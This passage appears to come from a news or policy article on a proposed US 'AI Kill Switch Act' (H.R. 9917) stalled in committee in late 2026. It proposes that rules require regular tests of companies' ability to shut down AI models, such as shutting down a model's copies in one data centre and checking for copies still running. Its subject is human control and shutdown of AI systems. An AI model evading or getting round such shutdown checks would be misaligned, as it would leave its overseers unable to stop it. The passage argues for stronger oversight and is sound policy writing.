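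Neither bill was close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. President Trump dismissed AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. On 26 November, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended on 3 January.

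If the bill passes, the rules will also need to require regular tests of the shutdown capability that companies would have to maintain. The bill doesn't require these tests, and the audit comes only after an order. Every few months, a company could shut down the copies of a model in one data centre while customers use an earlier version, then search for anything still running. This could reveal shutdown scripts that no longer reach every server.
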